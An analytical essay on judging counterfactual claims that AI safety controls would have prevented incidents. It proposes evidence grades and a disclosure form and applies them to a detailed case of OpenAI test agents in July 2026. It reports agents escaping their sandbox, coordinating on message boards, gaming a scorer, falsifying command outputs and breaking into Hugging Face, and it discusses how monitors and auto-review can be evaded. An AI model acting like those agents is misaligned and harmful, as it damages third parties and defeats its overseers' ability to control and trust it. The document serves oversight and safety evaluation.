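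*Where AI Assurance Might Go Wrong* (Bloomfield and Rushby, 2024) says that a case is finished only when every defeater has been refuted or accepted as a remaining risk. Google DeepMind listed several defeaters of its own, but the external reviewers found no estimate of the risks these defeaters left and no explanation of why those risks were acceptable.

### Where prevention claims enter

Suppose that an AI agent once copied a developer's private code to an outside server. The developer can use the claim that a new monitor would have prevented this in three ways:

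- **To show that the monitor works.** The incident serves as a test that the monitor passed.
- **To show that a past failure is closed.** Safety engineers keep a *hazard log*, a list of known dangers and what people have done about each. The claim lets somebody mark an entry as dealt with.
- **To show that the remaining risk is low.** The developer argues that, with the monitor in place, theft of code is now unlikely.

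Closing the entry requires more evidence than a passed test, because the monitor must stop the harm as well as flag it. Claiming that the remaining risk is low requires even more evidence, because the monitor must also work against routes to harm that no agent has used yet.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a *measured* claim, which states what a test found, from a *useful* claim, which is what the reader wants to know. For example, a developer who has measured that the monitor flagged the recorded session still has to justify the useful claim that it will stop the next theft. In the Gemini case, the external reviewers judged that the tests gave moderate support to the claim that the model did badly on the tasks Google DeepMind had designed, but only weak support to the claim that it lacked the abilities that matter in real use.

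A result supports a claim to the extent that it is more likely if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose that a good monitor catches 90 percent of incidents similar to a past incident, and a poor monitor catches 30 percent. If engineers finalized the monitor before seeing the past incident, catching it triples the odds that the monitor is good, because a good monitor is three times as likely to catch it. If they kept adjusting the monitor until it caught the incident, even a poor monitor would end up catching it, so the catch does not change the odds.

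In practice, people rarely know such percentages. The external reviewers tried this kind of weighing on the Gemini case and found that it made them examine the evidence from several angles, but the results were not directly useful.

Incidents can also be evidence against a safety case, and this use of them requires no counterfactual. Google DeepMind had assumed that people working under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm, and the reviewers replied with two incidents. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows systems. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty code that sent more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lost the firm over $460 million. One such event is enough to refute a claim that something cannot happen, but a claim that a control would have prevented the event needs evidence about what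 would have happened with the control in place.

### Leveson's objection and the replies

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, objects to using such arguments to certify systems at all. She writes in *Cost-Effective Safety Certification of Software-Intensive Systems* that people can always find an argument that a system is safe, even when it is dangerous. People who set out to prove a system safe concentrate on the evidence that it is. This is *confirmation bias*, the tendency to seek and interpret evidence in a way that supports what one already believes or wants to show.

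Leveson's main example is the Nimrod, a British military aircraft lost over Afghanistan in 2006. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) quotes Charles Haddon-Cave, who wrote the accident report, as saying that the aircraft's safety case was "riddled with errors" and "missed the key dangers". MIT's *risk management in the oil and gas industry* adds that the report named the use of safety cases as a major contributor to the accident and described a "culture of paper safety". This example shows that people can complete a safety case without finding the danger that matters, although one badly written case does not show that the method always fails.

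Prevention claims are especially open to this objection. If a developer replays an incident and the monitor raises an alarm, the developer can put that result straight into the safety case. If the monitor raises no alarm, the engineers adjust it and try again until it does, so the safety case reports a success either way.

Habli, Alexander and Hawkins (2020) defend safety cases and reject some objections as resting on false premises, such as the idea that people write safety cases only at the end of development. But they call the risk of confirmation bias a credible objection. Hobbs (2015), in *Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments*, says research has shown that it is extremely difficult or even impossible to produce a safety case free of this bias.

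Bloomfield and Rushby consider complacency and confirmation bias the main hazards in this kind of work. In their manifesto *Assurance 2.0* (2020), they propose requiring a case's writers to search systematically for defeaters and record the search in the case. They also recommend writing a *counter-case*, a full argument that the system is not safe. They consider outside reviewers a good defence against bias, but say that these reviewers are usually involved only occasionally, and mostly near the end.

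Six people put these ideas into practice when they reviewed the Gemini case, working about a day a week for three months. Following an approach they credit to Leveson, they tried to show that the model was not safe to deploy, and they wrote three counter-cases. Besides the problems with the evidence, they found that Google DeepMind had not defined "severe harm" or said which staff would use the model for what. So Leveson's advice to look for danger can work inside a safety case. However, Bloomfield helped to invent the review method and took part in the review, so the result is weak evidence that the method works better than others.

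Recording defeaters (reasons a claim might be false) has some independent support, because it resembles writing down reasons for other outcomes, which reduced hindsight bias in several experiments. It makes sense for someone other than the claim's author to record them, because an author can fill the list with defeaters that are easy to refute.

### Looking for danger without waiting for an incident

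A search for defeaters starts from a case that somebody has already written. *Safe by design?* (2020), a blog post about one of Leveson's talks, describes her argument for starting earlier, with engineers working out safety requirements while they design a system rather than evaluating its safety afterwards.

Leveson's method for doing this is Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, applied it to an AI agent that helps with research inside an AI company and might leak the company's code. The analysis has four steps:

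1. **List the losses and the hazards that lead to them.** One loss is the theft of the company's code. One hazard is that the agent sends sensitive data outside.
2. **Draw the control structure.** This diagram shows which people, teams and programs give commands to which others, and what information comes back.
3. **Ask how each command could be unsafe.** It could be missing, harmful in itself, given at the wrong time or in the wrong order, or kept up for the wrong length of time.
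4. **Work out how each unsafe command could come about.**

One danger is that the command to shut the agent down comes too late. Mylius describes a scenario in which the security team detects an attempted theft but delays the shutdown because managers want an urgent piece of research finished. In another scenario, the agent persuades a human auditor to approve suspicious work. The monitor could raise the alarm correctly in both scenarios.

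These are failures of timely action (condition A in the chain), and the analysis finds them without relying on an incident. It can also suggest other routes to the harm, which a reviewer needs to estimate N. In one scenario, the company wipes an agent's memory between tasks, but the agent leaves itself notes in ordinary files.

Leveson reports that analysts using STPA found so many ways for a new missile-defence system to launch by accident that its deployment and testing stopped for six months. In many of these scenarios, every component worked as intended. Bloomfield and Rushby say that no accident involving a modern aircraft has been caused by a failure to check that a system met its specification, and that the causes were safety requirements that didn't cover a hazard. A control can therefore pass every test its designers set and still fail to cover the hazard that causes the next accident.

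STPA doesn't show how likely a scenario is or how often a control would stop it, so it cannot replace testing. Some developers also consider it slow. Mylius responds by citing a trial at Google, in which two engineers working part-time for five months found defects. Google said that doing this work earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". This is also a prevention claim, and it would be much stronger if the engineers had found the defects without knowing about those incidents.

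### Proposed grades of evidence

The grades and disclosure form below are this reference's proposal, and no regulator or developer has adopted them. They are meant to prevent strongly worded claims based on weak evidence.

| Grade | Evidence | Wording it permits |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Somebody asserts that the control would have worked | "We think this control is relevant" |
| 1 | A reviewer has mapped the control to the attacker's steps on paper | "The control addresses the route used" |
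| 2 | Engineers have replayed the incident with a control tuned after it | "The revised control flags the recorded activity" |
| 3 | Engineers have replayed the incident with a version fixed before it, and have reported the false alarms | "The control as it stood before the incident flags the recorded activity, at this false-alarm rate" |
| 4 | Testers have re-enacted the incident with and without the control, and have tried adaptive attacks | "In re-enactments, the control stopped this share of attempts" |
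| 5 | Researchers have measured incidents in later use and compared them with what would be expected without the control | "The control reduced incidents of this kind by this measured amount" |

These phrases do not include "would have prevented the incident". At grade 4 or 5, a developer may add a probability that the control would have prevented the incident, but only with separate evidence that the control would have been running (condition R). Below grade 4, there is too little evidence about other routes (N) to support a probability.

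Grade 4 requires adaptive attacks because a monitor that does well may fail once somebody tries to get round it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that safeguards of this kind are imperfect, especially under attacks designed to make them fail. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) says that a safety argument based on monitoring and access controls is strongest when developers regularly test those controls with such attacks. It adds that the argument becomes much harder to sustain once models surpass people at software engineering and cybersecurity. A grade 4 result should therefore have an expiry date. Testers can skip the adaptive attacks for hazards that cannot adapt, such as a tumour.

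The grade describes the kind of evidence, not whether the result was good. The Swedish trial of AI in mammography is grade 5 evidence, but its confidence interval included the possibility of no effect, so the permitted wording would be "we found no clear reduction in interval cancers".

A narrow claim can also get a higher grade than a broad one. The evidence for airport metal detectors reached grade 5 for hijackings but not for terrorism as a whole. CISA saw firewalls block the SolarWinds malware on real networks during the attack. That is better evidence than any replay, but only for the claim that the firewall stopped the malware from connecting. The claim that bulk phone records would have exposed a 9/11 hijacker would get grade 1 at most, because its supporters had only traced the steps on paper.

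The grades do not cover whether the incident record is reliable. Raftari sorts statements about AI incidents into three levels: primary evidence from those involved or from official bodies, clearly attributed reporting by reputable outlets, and unverified material such as AI-generated summaries. A developer could use both scales, since even a careful replay proves little if the record is wrong.

### What each claim should disclose

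*Defeater Cards* (Gohar, Hunter and colleagues, 2026) offers a useful model for a disclosure form. The researchers reviewed 46 papers and drew up 16 criteria for documenting a defeater, including which version of the system it concerns, who raised it, what it assumes, what risk remains and what should trigger a new assessment. They have tried the cards on two example systems but have not yet studied how other people use them.

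A form for prevention claims needs some of the same entries and several others:

1. The control, its version, and the date on which engineers last changed it.
2. The exact claim, including what counts as prevention and over what period.
3. All incidents considered, the rule for choosing them, and any that helped to shape the control.
4. The evidence for each of the four conditions (R, D, A and N), with a range where there is a number.
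5. The false-alarm rate on ordinary activity.
6. Other routes to the same harm, including those that testers found.
7. Who made each judgment and what they knew about the incident at the time.
8. A result that would refute the claim, and a date for checking.
9. The grade and the wording it permits.

The list of incidents guards against reporting only the successes. The entry on who judged the incidents matters because people who know how an incident ended are more likely to say that somebody would have acted on an alert. The result that would refute the claim has to be something that could plausibly happen. "A similar incident occurs and the monitor fails" is too weak a test if such incidents happen once in ten years.

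An expiry date also deals with problems of timing. In *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) worked through the case of an invented robotics company that wants an AI agent to write code for its products. Three of the challenges they raised concerned timing: the delay between detection and response, growth in the AI's capabilities while the claim is in force, and code already in products the company has shipped.

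### A completed form

In another invented case, an AI agent building software in March found an administrator's password in a log file. It used the password to open a private code repository and copied the contents to an outside server. The company already had a monitor that read agents' commands and paused any agent that used a password it had not been given. But managers had exempted the build servers because the pauses delayed product releases.

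To find out what the monitor would have done, outside testers restarted the agent 400 times from the moment before it opened the log file. In 200 runs without the monitor, the agent copied the repository 140 times. In 200 runs with the monitor, it tried 140 times and succeeded 44 times. (The equal number of attempts keeps the arithmetic simple.) The company's usual staff handled the alarms along with their normal work.

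| Entry | What the company discloses |
|---|---|
| Control | Password monitor, version 2.3, unchanged since 10 January |
| Claim | If the monitor had covered the build servers, the agent would not have copied the repository during its task in March |
| Incidents considered | Every case between 10 January and 30 June in which an agent used a password it was not given. Logs survive for 92% of sessions. A search found five cases, none of which shaped the monitor. In replays, it flagged four, including the March incident, and missed one in which the password was in a screenshot |
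| R: running | Six of ten managers would have ended the exemption: 60% (26–88%) |
| D: flagged | The monitor paused the agent in 126 of 140 attempts: 90% (84–94%) |
| A: the stop held | The pause held in 120 of those 126 runs: 95% (90–98%). In the other six, staff released the agent by mistake |
| N: no other route | The agent found no other way in 96 of those 120 runs: 80% (72–87%) |
| False alarms | 240 pauses in 60,000 ordinary sessions over 30 days: 0.4%, or eight a day |
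| Other routes | Asking another agent to copy the code (15 runs), and pasting the code into a public web form (9 runs) |
| Who judged | The managers saw the proposal to end the exemption as it stood in February and did not know about the incident. The outside testers knew about it. The monitor's designers ran the replays |
| What would refute it | In a new test by 31 December, the monitor stops fewer than 55% of 200 attempts by the same agent |
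| Grade | 4 |

The brackets give 95 percent confidence intervals. The probability that a running monitor would have prevented the theft is 0.90 × 0.95 × 0.80, or about 69 percent. Comparing the two sets of runs gives the same result, since 1 − 44/140 is also about 69 percent. Including the chance that managers would have ended the exemption lowers the probability to 0.60 × 0.69, or about 41 percent. It would be about 16 percent if both of those factors were at the low ends of their ranges, and about 67 percent if both were at the high ends.

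The threshold for refuting the claim makes this a serious test. A monitor that really stops 69 percent of attempts would score below 55 percent by chance less than once in a thousand tests, while one that stops only half would do so about nine times in ten.

The safety case also has to cover an agent that knows about the monitor. The testers ran another 200 trials in which they explained in the instructions what the monitor reads. The agent again tried to copy the repository 140 times, and the monitor prevented 56 of those attempts (40 percent, with a range of 32 to 49 percent). The company has since ended the exemption, and the monitor was running in 970 of 1,000 sessions checked. The company should therefore expect the monitor to stop about 39 percent of such attempts (0.97 × 0.40).

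Under the proposal, the company may write, "In re-enactments of the March incident, the monitor stopped 69 percent of attempts to copy the repository, and 40 percent when the agent knew what the monitor reads." It may add that the monitor would have had about a 41 percent chance of preventing the incident, given the exemption policy at the time. Without these rules, it could have written that the monitor "detects 90 percent of attempts" and "would have caught the March incident". Both statements are true of the tests, but a customer would probably take them to mean the problem was solved.

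The form also shows what to fix. The monitor can't read screenshots, and agents can ask other agents for help. Better detection of passwords in text would do little to fix either problem. Even 600 runs cover only one incident and one agent, so they show little about how well the monitor would work against a different kind of theft.

### Objections to the proposal

A re-enactment with outside testers could take as long as the external review of the Gemini case, which took about four person-months for only one round of comments. A developer who cannot spare that much effort can still make a claim at grade 1 or 2 and use the weaker wording. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that the effort should depend on how much is at stake in the decision, and this applies to re-enactments too. One is probably needed before a company gives agents access to its most sensitive systems, but not when a team is choosing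 between two cheap filters.

One part of the objection stands. Large developers can afford higher grades than small ones, so the wording will partly reflect their budgets.

Publishing an honest form in full would be reckless, because it names the routes that got past the monitor and would reveal the controls to attackers. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends that developers who must keep evidence secret say that it exists, explain its role in the argument and, where possible, let trusted outside reviewers see it. A developer could publish the grade, the wording, the number of incidents and the success rates, and show the alternative routes and alarm thresholds only to the reviewers.

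The public then has to trust people whom the developer may have chosen, and customers have the same problem. Barrett and colleagues found that companies building on a frontier model would benefit from a safety case for the model, but that developers do not currently provide one. A form with some entries withheld would give those customers more information than they have now, but not enough to check the claim.

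**There are too few incidents.** This objection is correct for grade 5. Suppose a company has four serious incidents a year and a new control halves the rate. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting the change, the company would need about 11 years of records from before the control and 11 years from after. If ten similar companies shared their records, a little over a year on each side would be enough. That is a good reason for developers to share incident reports, but the shared records would still provide little evidence about catastrophes.

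Grades 3 and 4 need fewer incidents. A re-enactment can produce hundreds of runs from a single incident, but those runs still count as one incident. Developers can't make a prevention claim about dangers that have never caused an incident, so they have to rely on methods such as STPA and on tests of invented attacks.

**Strict rules would discourage people from learning.** An engineer who must fill in a long form before suggesting a fix may stop suggesting fixes. The rules should apply only when somebody presents a claim to other people as evidence, in a safety case, a public report or a sales document. In an internal review, anyone should be free to say "this might have helped" and to install a cheap control on that basis. A company can act on grade 0 evidence as long as it doesn't present that evidence as stronger than it is.

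A more serious danger is that a developer that publishes a careful form with a grade of 2 and a modest percentage may look worse to outsiders than a competitor that publishes nothing. The reviewers of the Gemini case had a similar worry that criticism might discourage developers from sharing their safety cases. Regulators and customers could reduce the problem by treating a missing form as grade 0, but the proposal cannot make them do so.

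**The numbers would look more certain than they are.** NASA (2016) reviewed methods for calculating confidence in safety arguments and knew of little evidence that any of them gives trustworthy results. The form avoids part of this problem because it takes its percentages from counts that readers can check and does not combine them into a score for the whole safety case. However, the example's estimate for R comes from ten managers imagining a decision they never faced. Where a condition rests on judgment alone, the developer should give the range first and leave out the overall probability if the range is too wide to be useful.

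Leveson's objection also applies to the form. People who want a particular answer can choose sympathetic testers, set a criterion for refutation that the claim will easily avoid, or stop searching for incidents once they have enough successes. Requiring them to write these choices down makes the bias easier to find, but only if the form is read by a reviewer with the time and independence to disagree.

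## Worked example: OpenAI's claims after the Hugging Face intrusion

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. In its account, published on 26 August, OpenAI made three claims about what certain controls would have done if the agents had faced them. Because these claims are also hypothetical, they need the same scrutiny as the claim about the login check.

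### From a message board to an intrusion

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of how well a model can find and exploit flaws in software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without direct internet access. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards so that the test would show the models' full abilities. The agents could still fetch software packages from an internal service that was connected to the internet. They used this service to exchange messages and to get out of their sandboxes.

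METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) estimates that about 1,200 agents used the main message board between 8 and 13 July and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Roughly 95 percent of the agents involved ran on a research model that OpenAI did not intend to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Much of this happened because some of the test's tasks were impossible. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and OpenAI found that those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks the agents discussed on the board. Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the right answers by cheating. But they believed that an automatic scorer would also check how they got those answers, and METR found that most of the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how this scorer worked. OpenAI's version of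 the test had no such check, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

| Time (UTC) | What the agents did | What people did |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | One leaves the first note asking other agents for a file | |
| Late May | They reach the internet through the package service | An OpenAI team sees message-board activity and forbidden internet access |
| 26–27 June | They gain administrator rights over the package service | A security alert leads responders to the message board; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
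| 4–6 July | Their heavy traffic crashes the service | Responders find the break-in, rebuild the service and block the known routes |
| 7 July | | OpenAI resumes its cybersecurity tests |
| 8 July, 00:06 | They reach the internet again | |
| 8 July, 16:01 | One posts on a new message board | |
| 9 July, 08:30 | They run code in a workspace that a customer rents from the cloud company Modal | |
| 10 July, 09:41 | One finds 14 working Hugging Face credentials in a public dataset and shares them | |
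| 11 July, 04:38 | One gets a Hugging Face server to disclose internal data | |
| 11 July, 16:07 | One runs a command on a Hugging Face server | |
| 13 July | They lose access to Hugging Face | Hugging Face locks them out |
| 16 July | | Hugging Face announces the intrusion |
| 19 July | They take over part of OpenAI's own research systems | An alert at 12:03 starts an investigation, and responders begin stopping the test at 17:37 |
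| 20–21 July | | OpenAI links its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and announces its role |

The agents returned to the internet on 8 July, and Hugging Face's data was first disclosed about 77 hours later, on 11 July.

### Two versions of the claims

OpenAI published a blog post and a longer technical report on the same day. The claims concern three controls:

- **The production prompt and harness.** A system prompt is a set of standing instructions to a model, and a harness is the software that connects the model to its tools. Customers' models run with more protective versions than the test used.
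- **Auto-review.** A second model checks actions that need elevated permissions before they run. It then blocks a risky action or asks the user to confirm it.
- **Chain-of-thought monitoring.** A program reads a model's written reasoning and its actions, and alerts staff to signs of misbehaviour.

The blog post and the technical report's section on production safeguards differ in ways that matter.

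| Control | Blog post | Technical report |
|---|---|---|
| Production prompt and harness | The tendency to compromise infrastructure "can drop over 100x" with ChatGPT's version | "In preliminary experiments", it can fall below 1 percent of the baseline with the version from Codex, OpenAI's coding tool |
| Auto-review | It would have flagged "a multitude" of dangerous actions | "In preliminary experiments", it would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run tested |
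| Chain-of-thought monitoring | It would have caught the initial activity and paged the security team more than a day before the breach | The same sentence |

The blog post omits the warning that the results for the prompt and for auto-review are preliminary. The technical report includes this warning, but only a few pages after it first gives both results. OpenAI does not explain why it names ChatGPT in one place and Codex in the other. It may have run two experiments, or one of the names may be a mistake.

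### A hundredfold drop

The production-prompt result comes from a re-enactment with a comparison group, which is better evidence than a replay. But OpenAI does not give the number of runs or the baseline rate. The phrase "can drop" also does not make clear whether a hundredfold reduction was typical or the best of several results.

OpenAI also does not name the model it tested. It created this test after the incident and stopped all use of the main research model on 25 July. METR staff, who visited between 29 July and 16 August, were told that even OpenAI's own researchers could not use the model. Unless OpenAI ran the experiment in the few days before the shutdown, the result comes from a model that played a smaller part in the attack or none.

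Other agents may also have weakened the effect of any prompt. The OpenAI blog post describes an agent that hesitated to run unauthorised code on Hugging Face's systems, then continued after another agent posted "GO" on the message board with a six-minute deadline. A test of one agent at a time would not include this kind of pressure, and OpenAI does not say whether its test had a message board.

A prompt can make each agent much less likely to attack and yet may barely reduce the chance of an incident when many agents are running. If the prompt had cut the number of attackers a hundredfold, about seven of the 700 would have remained. If agents acted independently and an average of seven attacked, the chance that none would attack would be about 1 in 1,000. But the agents did not act independently. Seven attackers would have had far less help than 700 and might never have got into Hugging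 Face, although one agent that posted working credentials could have drawn in others.

Written rules also might not have been enough. According to METR, the task instructions already told agents to use only one specified flaw and warned that other approaches would fail, but agents spent days trying to get round that rule. However, the production prompt differs in telling a model to stay within bounds and avoid harm, and Anthropic's experiments with Claude Opus 4.7 suggest that clearer information about what is off limits can help.

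### What auto-review would have flagged

OpenAI tested auto-review by replaying recorded runs through it. OpenAI does not say how many runs it used, how it chose them or how often auto-review flags harmless actions.

A control that blocks "most of the dangerous actions" could be nearly perfect or weak. Suppose that an intrusion takes five dangerous steps and that auto-review has an 80 percent chance of blocking each attempt. An agent that gets one try at each step has about a 1 in 3,000 chance of completing all five. With ten independent tries at each step, the chance rises to about 57 percent. Hundreds of persistent agents sharing their discoveries are closer to the second case. And if auto-review always misses one kind of action, an agent that discovers this gap can get through it every time.

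The replay cannot show what the agents would have done after the first block. Auto-review might also have allowed posts to the message board, since METR notes that posting there took only the minimal permissions needed to install packages. An unattended test has no user to confirm risky actions, so OpenAI would have had to decide whether auto-review should block or allow them.

OpenAI also claims in the technical report that the filters that stop customers from using its models for hacking would have flagged the models' high-risk ExploitGym answers as unsafe. METR thinks it likely that the filters would have blocked many of the actions in the attack. But OpenAI had switched them off because ExploitGym asks models to hack, and filters that flag the answers OpenAI wanted to measure would have made the test useless. OpenAI's claim also does not show that the filters can distinguish the assigned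 hacking from an attack on another company.

### Whether the monitor would have been running

The monitoring claim is the most specific of OpenAI's claims and the most relevant to preventing the intrusion. OpenAI supposes that its "currently deployed" monitor, the one in use in August, had been running during the incident, and so assumes condition R of the chain, that the control was running where the agents acted.

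Before the intrusion, OpenAI monitored many training runs of its frontier models and a significant majority of its internal coding agents' work, but not these tests. OpenAI explains that its monitoring had focused on coding rather than research.

The reason for switching off the hacking filters does not apply to a monitor, which reads and reports without blocking anything, so OpenAI could have run one without spoiling the test. It may have decided against this because of the computing power required, since it now describes a significant increase in the computing power it uses for monitoring. Without records of that decision, nobody outside the company can estimate how close it came to monitoring these tests in July.

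The prospects for future tests are better because OpenAI now requires monitoring whenever a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools in reinforcement-learning training or evaluation. OpenAI aims to extend monitoring to every workload in which any model has tools, but has not yet done so.

### Whether it would have raised the alarm

On condition D, that the control flagged the activity, OpenAI says its monitors were "very effective" in retrospective evaluations but gives no detection rate.

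OpenAI discloses that hindsight shaped its reviews. While studying past runs, it used what it had learned from the investigation to improve its monitor's recall, meaning the share of bad runs that the monitor catches, for the kinds of behaviour seen in the incident. OpenAI does not say whether the "currently deployed" monitor includes those improvements. If the monitor does include them, OpenAI tested it on the same incident that had shaped it, and a good result was nearly certain. The result is much more impressive if the deployed monitor predates the incident.

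Neither document contains a false-alarm rate. OpenAI writes that its retrospective reviews covered millions of runs. If the monitor covered a million runs a month and wrongly marked 1 in 1,000 as severe, staff would receive about 33 false pages a day, which would take nearly 17 hours to check at half an hour each. At 1 in 10,000, they would receive about three a day, which a team could handle. False alarms may be especially common in a hacking test, because much of even an honest agent's reasoning is about breaking into systems.

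OpenAI also does not define the "initial relevant activity" or say which moment it counts as the breach. If the breach was the first disclosure of data at 04:38 on 11 July, an alert at 04:00 on 10 July would make the claim true. By then the agents would have had internet access for nearly 52 hours and been inside the Modal customer's workspace for more than 19. An alert could have prevented that earlier intrusion only if it had come at least 44 hours before the Hugging Face breach, so the claim does not cover it.

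METR used GPT-5.6 Sol to read about 1,300 transcripts and found that it often interpreted them in the agent's favor. For example, it did not clearly identify a pull request, a proposed change to Hugging Face's code, as malicious and deceptive. A monitor built on a similar model might miss things for the same reason. Anthropic's monitor made this mistake when it accepted Claude Mythos 5's reasoning that it was in a simulated environment.

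The agents also learned to falsify the recorded results of their own commands. METR found this in at least 96 transcripts, or about 7 percent. These falsifications were small, obvious tests, and the steps that set them up were still visible. OpenAI writes in the technical report that no manipulation it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The two accounts are compatible if the monitors use different logs from the ones METR received, or if OpenAI means only that no agent altered existing log entries. OpenAI should say which, because a monitor that relies on false results can reach the wrong conclusion.

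### Whether anyone would have stopped the agents

OpenAI claims that the monitor would have paged the security team, not that the team would have stopped the attack. Condition A requires someone to act in time, and the incident provides evidence on this point.

In late May, a team saw an agent using the message board, as well as forbidden internet access, but the tests continued. On 27 June, an alert led responders to an ExploitGym run in which agents were using the package service to exchange messages and reach other parts of the network. The responders understood the activity well enough to describe it, but on-call staff advised that stopping the run was not required. OpenAI describes this alert in the technical report but omits it from the blog post.

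The response on 5 July was stronger. Responders took the package service offline, withdrew the agents' credentials and closed the routes they knew about. But OpenAI writes that the leaders in charge did not know about the message board or understand how significant the agents' communication was. The tests resumed two days later.

The behaviour had already been detected in June, so another alert about it could have met the same response, particularly if staff had come to see cheating and probing as normal for this test. But the monitor could have given the leaders information they lacked on 5 July. An alert that quoted agents planning an attack on an outside company would have been harder to dismiss than one about unusual network traffic.

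OpenAI has since changed the rule for responders. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour, and staff are expected to pause the activity if they cannot confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Previously, a test continued unless somebody decided to stop it. OpenAI is also working on a way to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page.

Under the new rule, the responders on 27 June should have paused the run, because they knew that the activity was real. They could still have avoided a pause by classing it as less severe, so the outcome depends heavily on how OpenAI defines its severity levels, which it was still developing in August. The claim also applies a new monitor to an old incident, and a reviewer who assumes the current monitor was running in July 2026 has to decide whether to assume the current response rule as well. Timely action is much more likely with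 both than with the monitor alone, but the result then describes the combined effect of two controls.

### Whether the agents would have found another way

The repairs of 5 and 6 July are the best evidence on whether condition N holds, that is, whether no other route led to the same harm. They worked at first, blocking three attempts to reach outside addresses on 6 July. The earliest runs in METR's data began at about 21:00 on 7 July, after OpenAI had resumed testing. About three hours later, agents reached the internet by a new route. They also rebuilt their message board in a different part of the package service.

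If a page on 8 July had led staff to close that route and restart the test, the agents would probably have found another one. If staff had instead paused every run and kept them paused, the agents could not have looked for another route. N therefore depends on what the responders would have done after the page. On 20 July, they blocked ExploitGym altogether and initially cut off outbound network access for all workloads in that research environment. The same response on 8 July would very probably have stopped these agents from breaching Hugging Face three days later.

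Even then, agents in other work might have caused a similar incident. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated research workload had used other people's exposed credentials to create a repository on Hugging Face. They reached Hugging Face through a web service that OpenAI provided for research. A pause that covered only ExploitGym would have left that route open.

### OpenAI's best case

The monitor would probably have noticed something, because the agents often wrote plainly about what they were doing. One wrote, "We're attacking third-party HF using leaked token", and added that this might be outside the intended scope. A reader could have found that alarming without hindsight.

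The monitor would also have had many chances to raise an alert. More than 50 agents were using the main message board within a few hours of its first message. Even if the monitor had only a 5 percent chance of flagging each agent, independently of the others, the chance of at least one alert would have been 1 − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 92 percent. But the alerts would not have been independent, because the agents mostly ran on one model, and a monitor that missed one agent could have missed them all for the same reason.

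A day's warning would have given OpenAI enough time to protect Hugging Face if it had responded as quickly as it did on 19 July. Responders that day began stopping the test 5 hours and 34 minutes after an alert that OpenAI took seriously. That delay let agents read 956 secrets from an OpenAI credential store.

OpenAI was also fairly careful about what it promised, writing that "Future incidents may not resemble this one" and that no single control should ever be assumed to be fully robust. It also published the account of 27 June, which is the strongest evidence against reading its monitoring claim as a claim of prevention.

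METR found that the agents frequently reasoned about evading automated security checks, though rarely about evading people. They showed little interest in disguising their reasoning, and one wrote, "Our thoughts aren't necessarily logged?" METR is not sure why they thought the scorer would ignore their reasoning. A future agent that knows about the monitor might write less freely, however, so replaying July's transcripts provides little evidence of how well the monitor would do against that agent.

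### Critics and the outside investigation

Some critics say that catching such open misbehaviour is the least production safeguards should do. They think the worst failure was that staff repeatedly saw agents communicating and did not treat it as an emergency. The record supports them on this point, so better detection would have fixed only part of the problem. Others worry that OpenAI is preparing only for a repeat of the same incident, or that heavy reliance on monitoring could eventually teach models to hide their reasoning. In response to the first worry, OpenAI says it prioritises general techniques for unforeseen kinds of misbehaviour, but it has not published evidence that its monitor catches such misbehaviour.

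Critics also make prevention claims. Some press coverage suggested that long-established network isolation might have prevented the hacking. Like the claim about the SolarWinds firewall, this one relies on a physical mechanism. If the package service had held copies of the necessary software and had no internet connection, agents could not have used it to get out, however many flaws they found in it, and no human would have needed to read an alert. But OpenAI would have had to keep the copies up to date and cut off the other services that led outside. The critics also know which service the agents used, which makes its internet connection look like a more obvious mistake than it may have seemed in May.

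No outsider has confirmed OpenAI's claims. Two METR employees and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' behaviour. Greenblatt (2026) explains in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that their investigation did not cover the effectiveness of safeguards or OpenAI's plans for preventing a repeat. The investigators did not see OpenAI's report before publication, and confirming its contents was not their task.

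OpenAI also limited the investigators to the period from 26 June to 13 July, which left out the first message boards in May and the attack on OpenAI's own systems on 19 July. The investigators could not run the main research model. They relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, which had taken part in the attack, and could not rule out that it had misled them. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although METR writes that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where the report notes it. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000.

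The investigation had some independence, though some critics concluded that it had none. METR published findings that embarrass OpenAI and described the investigation's limits itself. OpenAI also invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data when they pointed out gaps. But METR acknowledges that its wish not to discourage companies from inviting outsiders in influenced some drafting and redaction decisions. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, covered the two accounts together, under a headline that also referred to what OpenAI had not disclosed. METR's report was published on the same day as OpenAI's, but it would be a mistake to take it as support for the prevention claims.

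### Was the attack foreseeable?

California sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*Los Angeles Times*, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*). A court considering this claim will know how the tests ended, just as the students who judged the city after its flood knew about the flood.

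OpenAI writes in its blog post that, with the benefit of hindsight, some early signals "should have triggered an earlier response", but in its technical report it writes that they "could have". "Should have" is the stronger claim because it concedes that staff had enough reason to respond earlier, not only that an earlier response was possible.

The evidence best supports a narrow version of the state's claim. By 7 July, people at OpenAI had seen agents exchange messages and reach the internet against the rules, and responders had found that somebody or something had taken administrator-level control of the package service. Together, these facts showed without hindsight that another escape was a real danger, although different people knew different parts and had not put them together.

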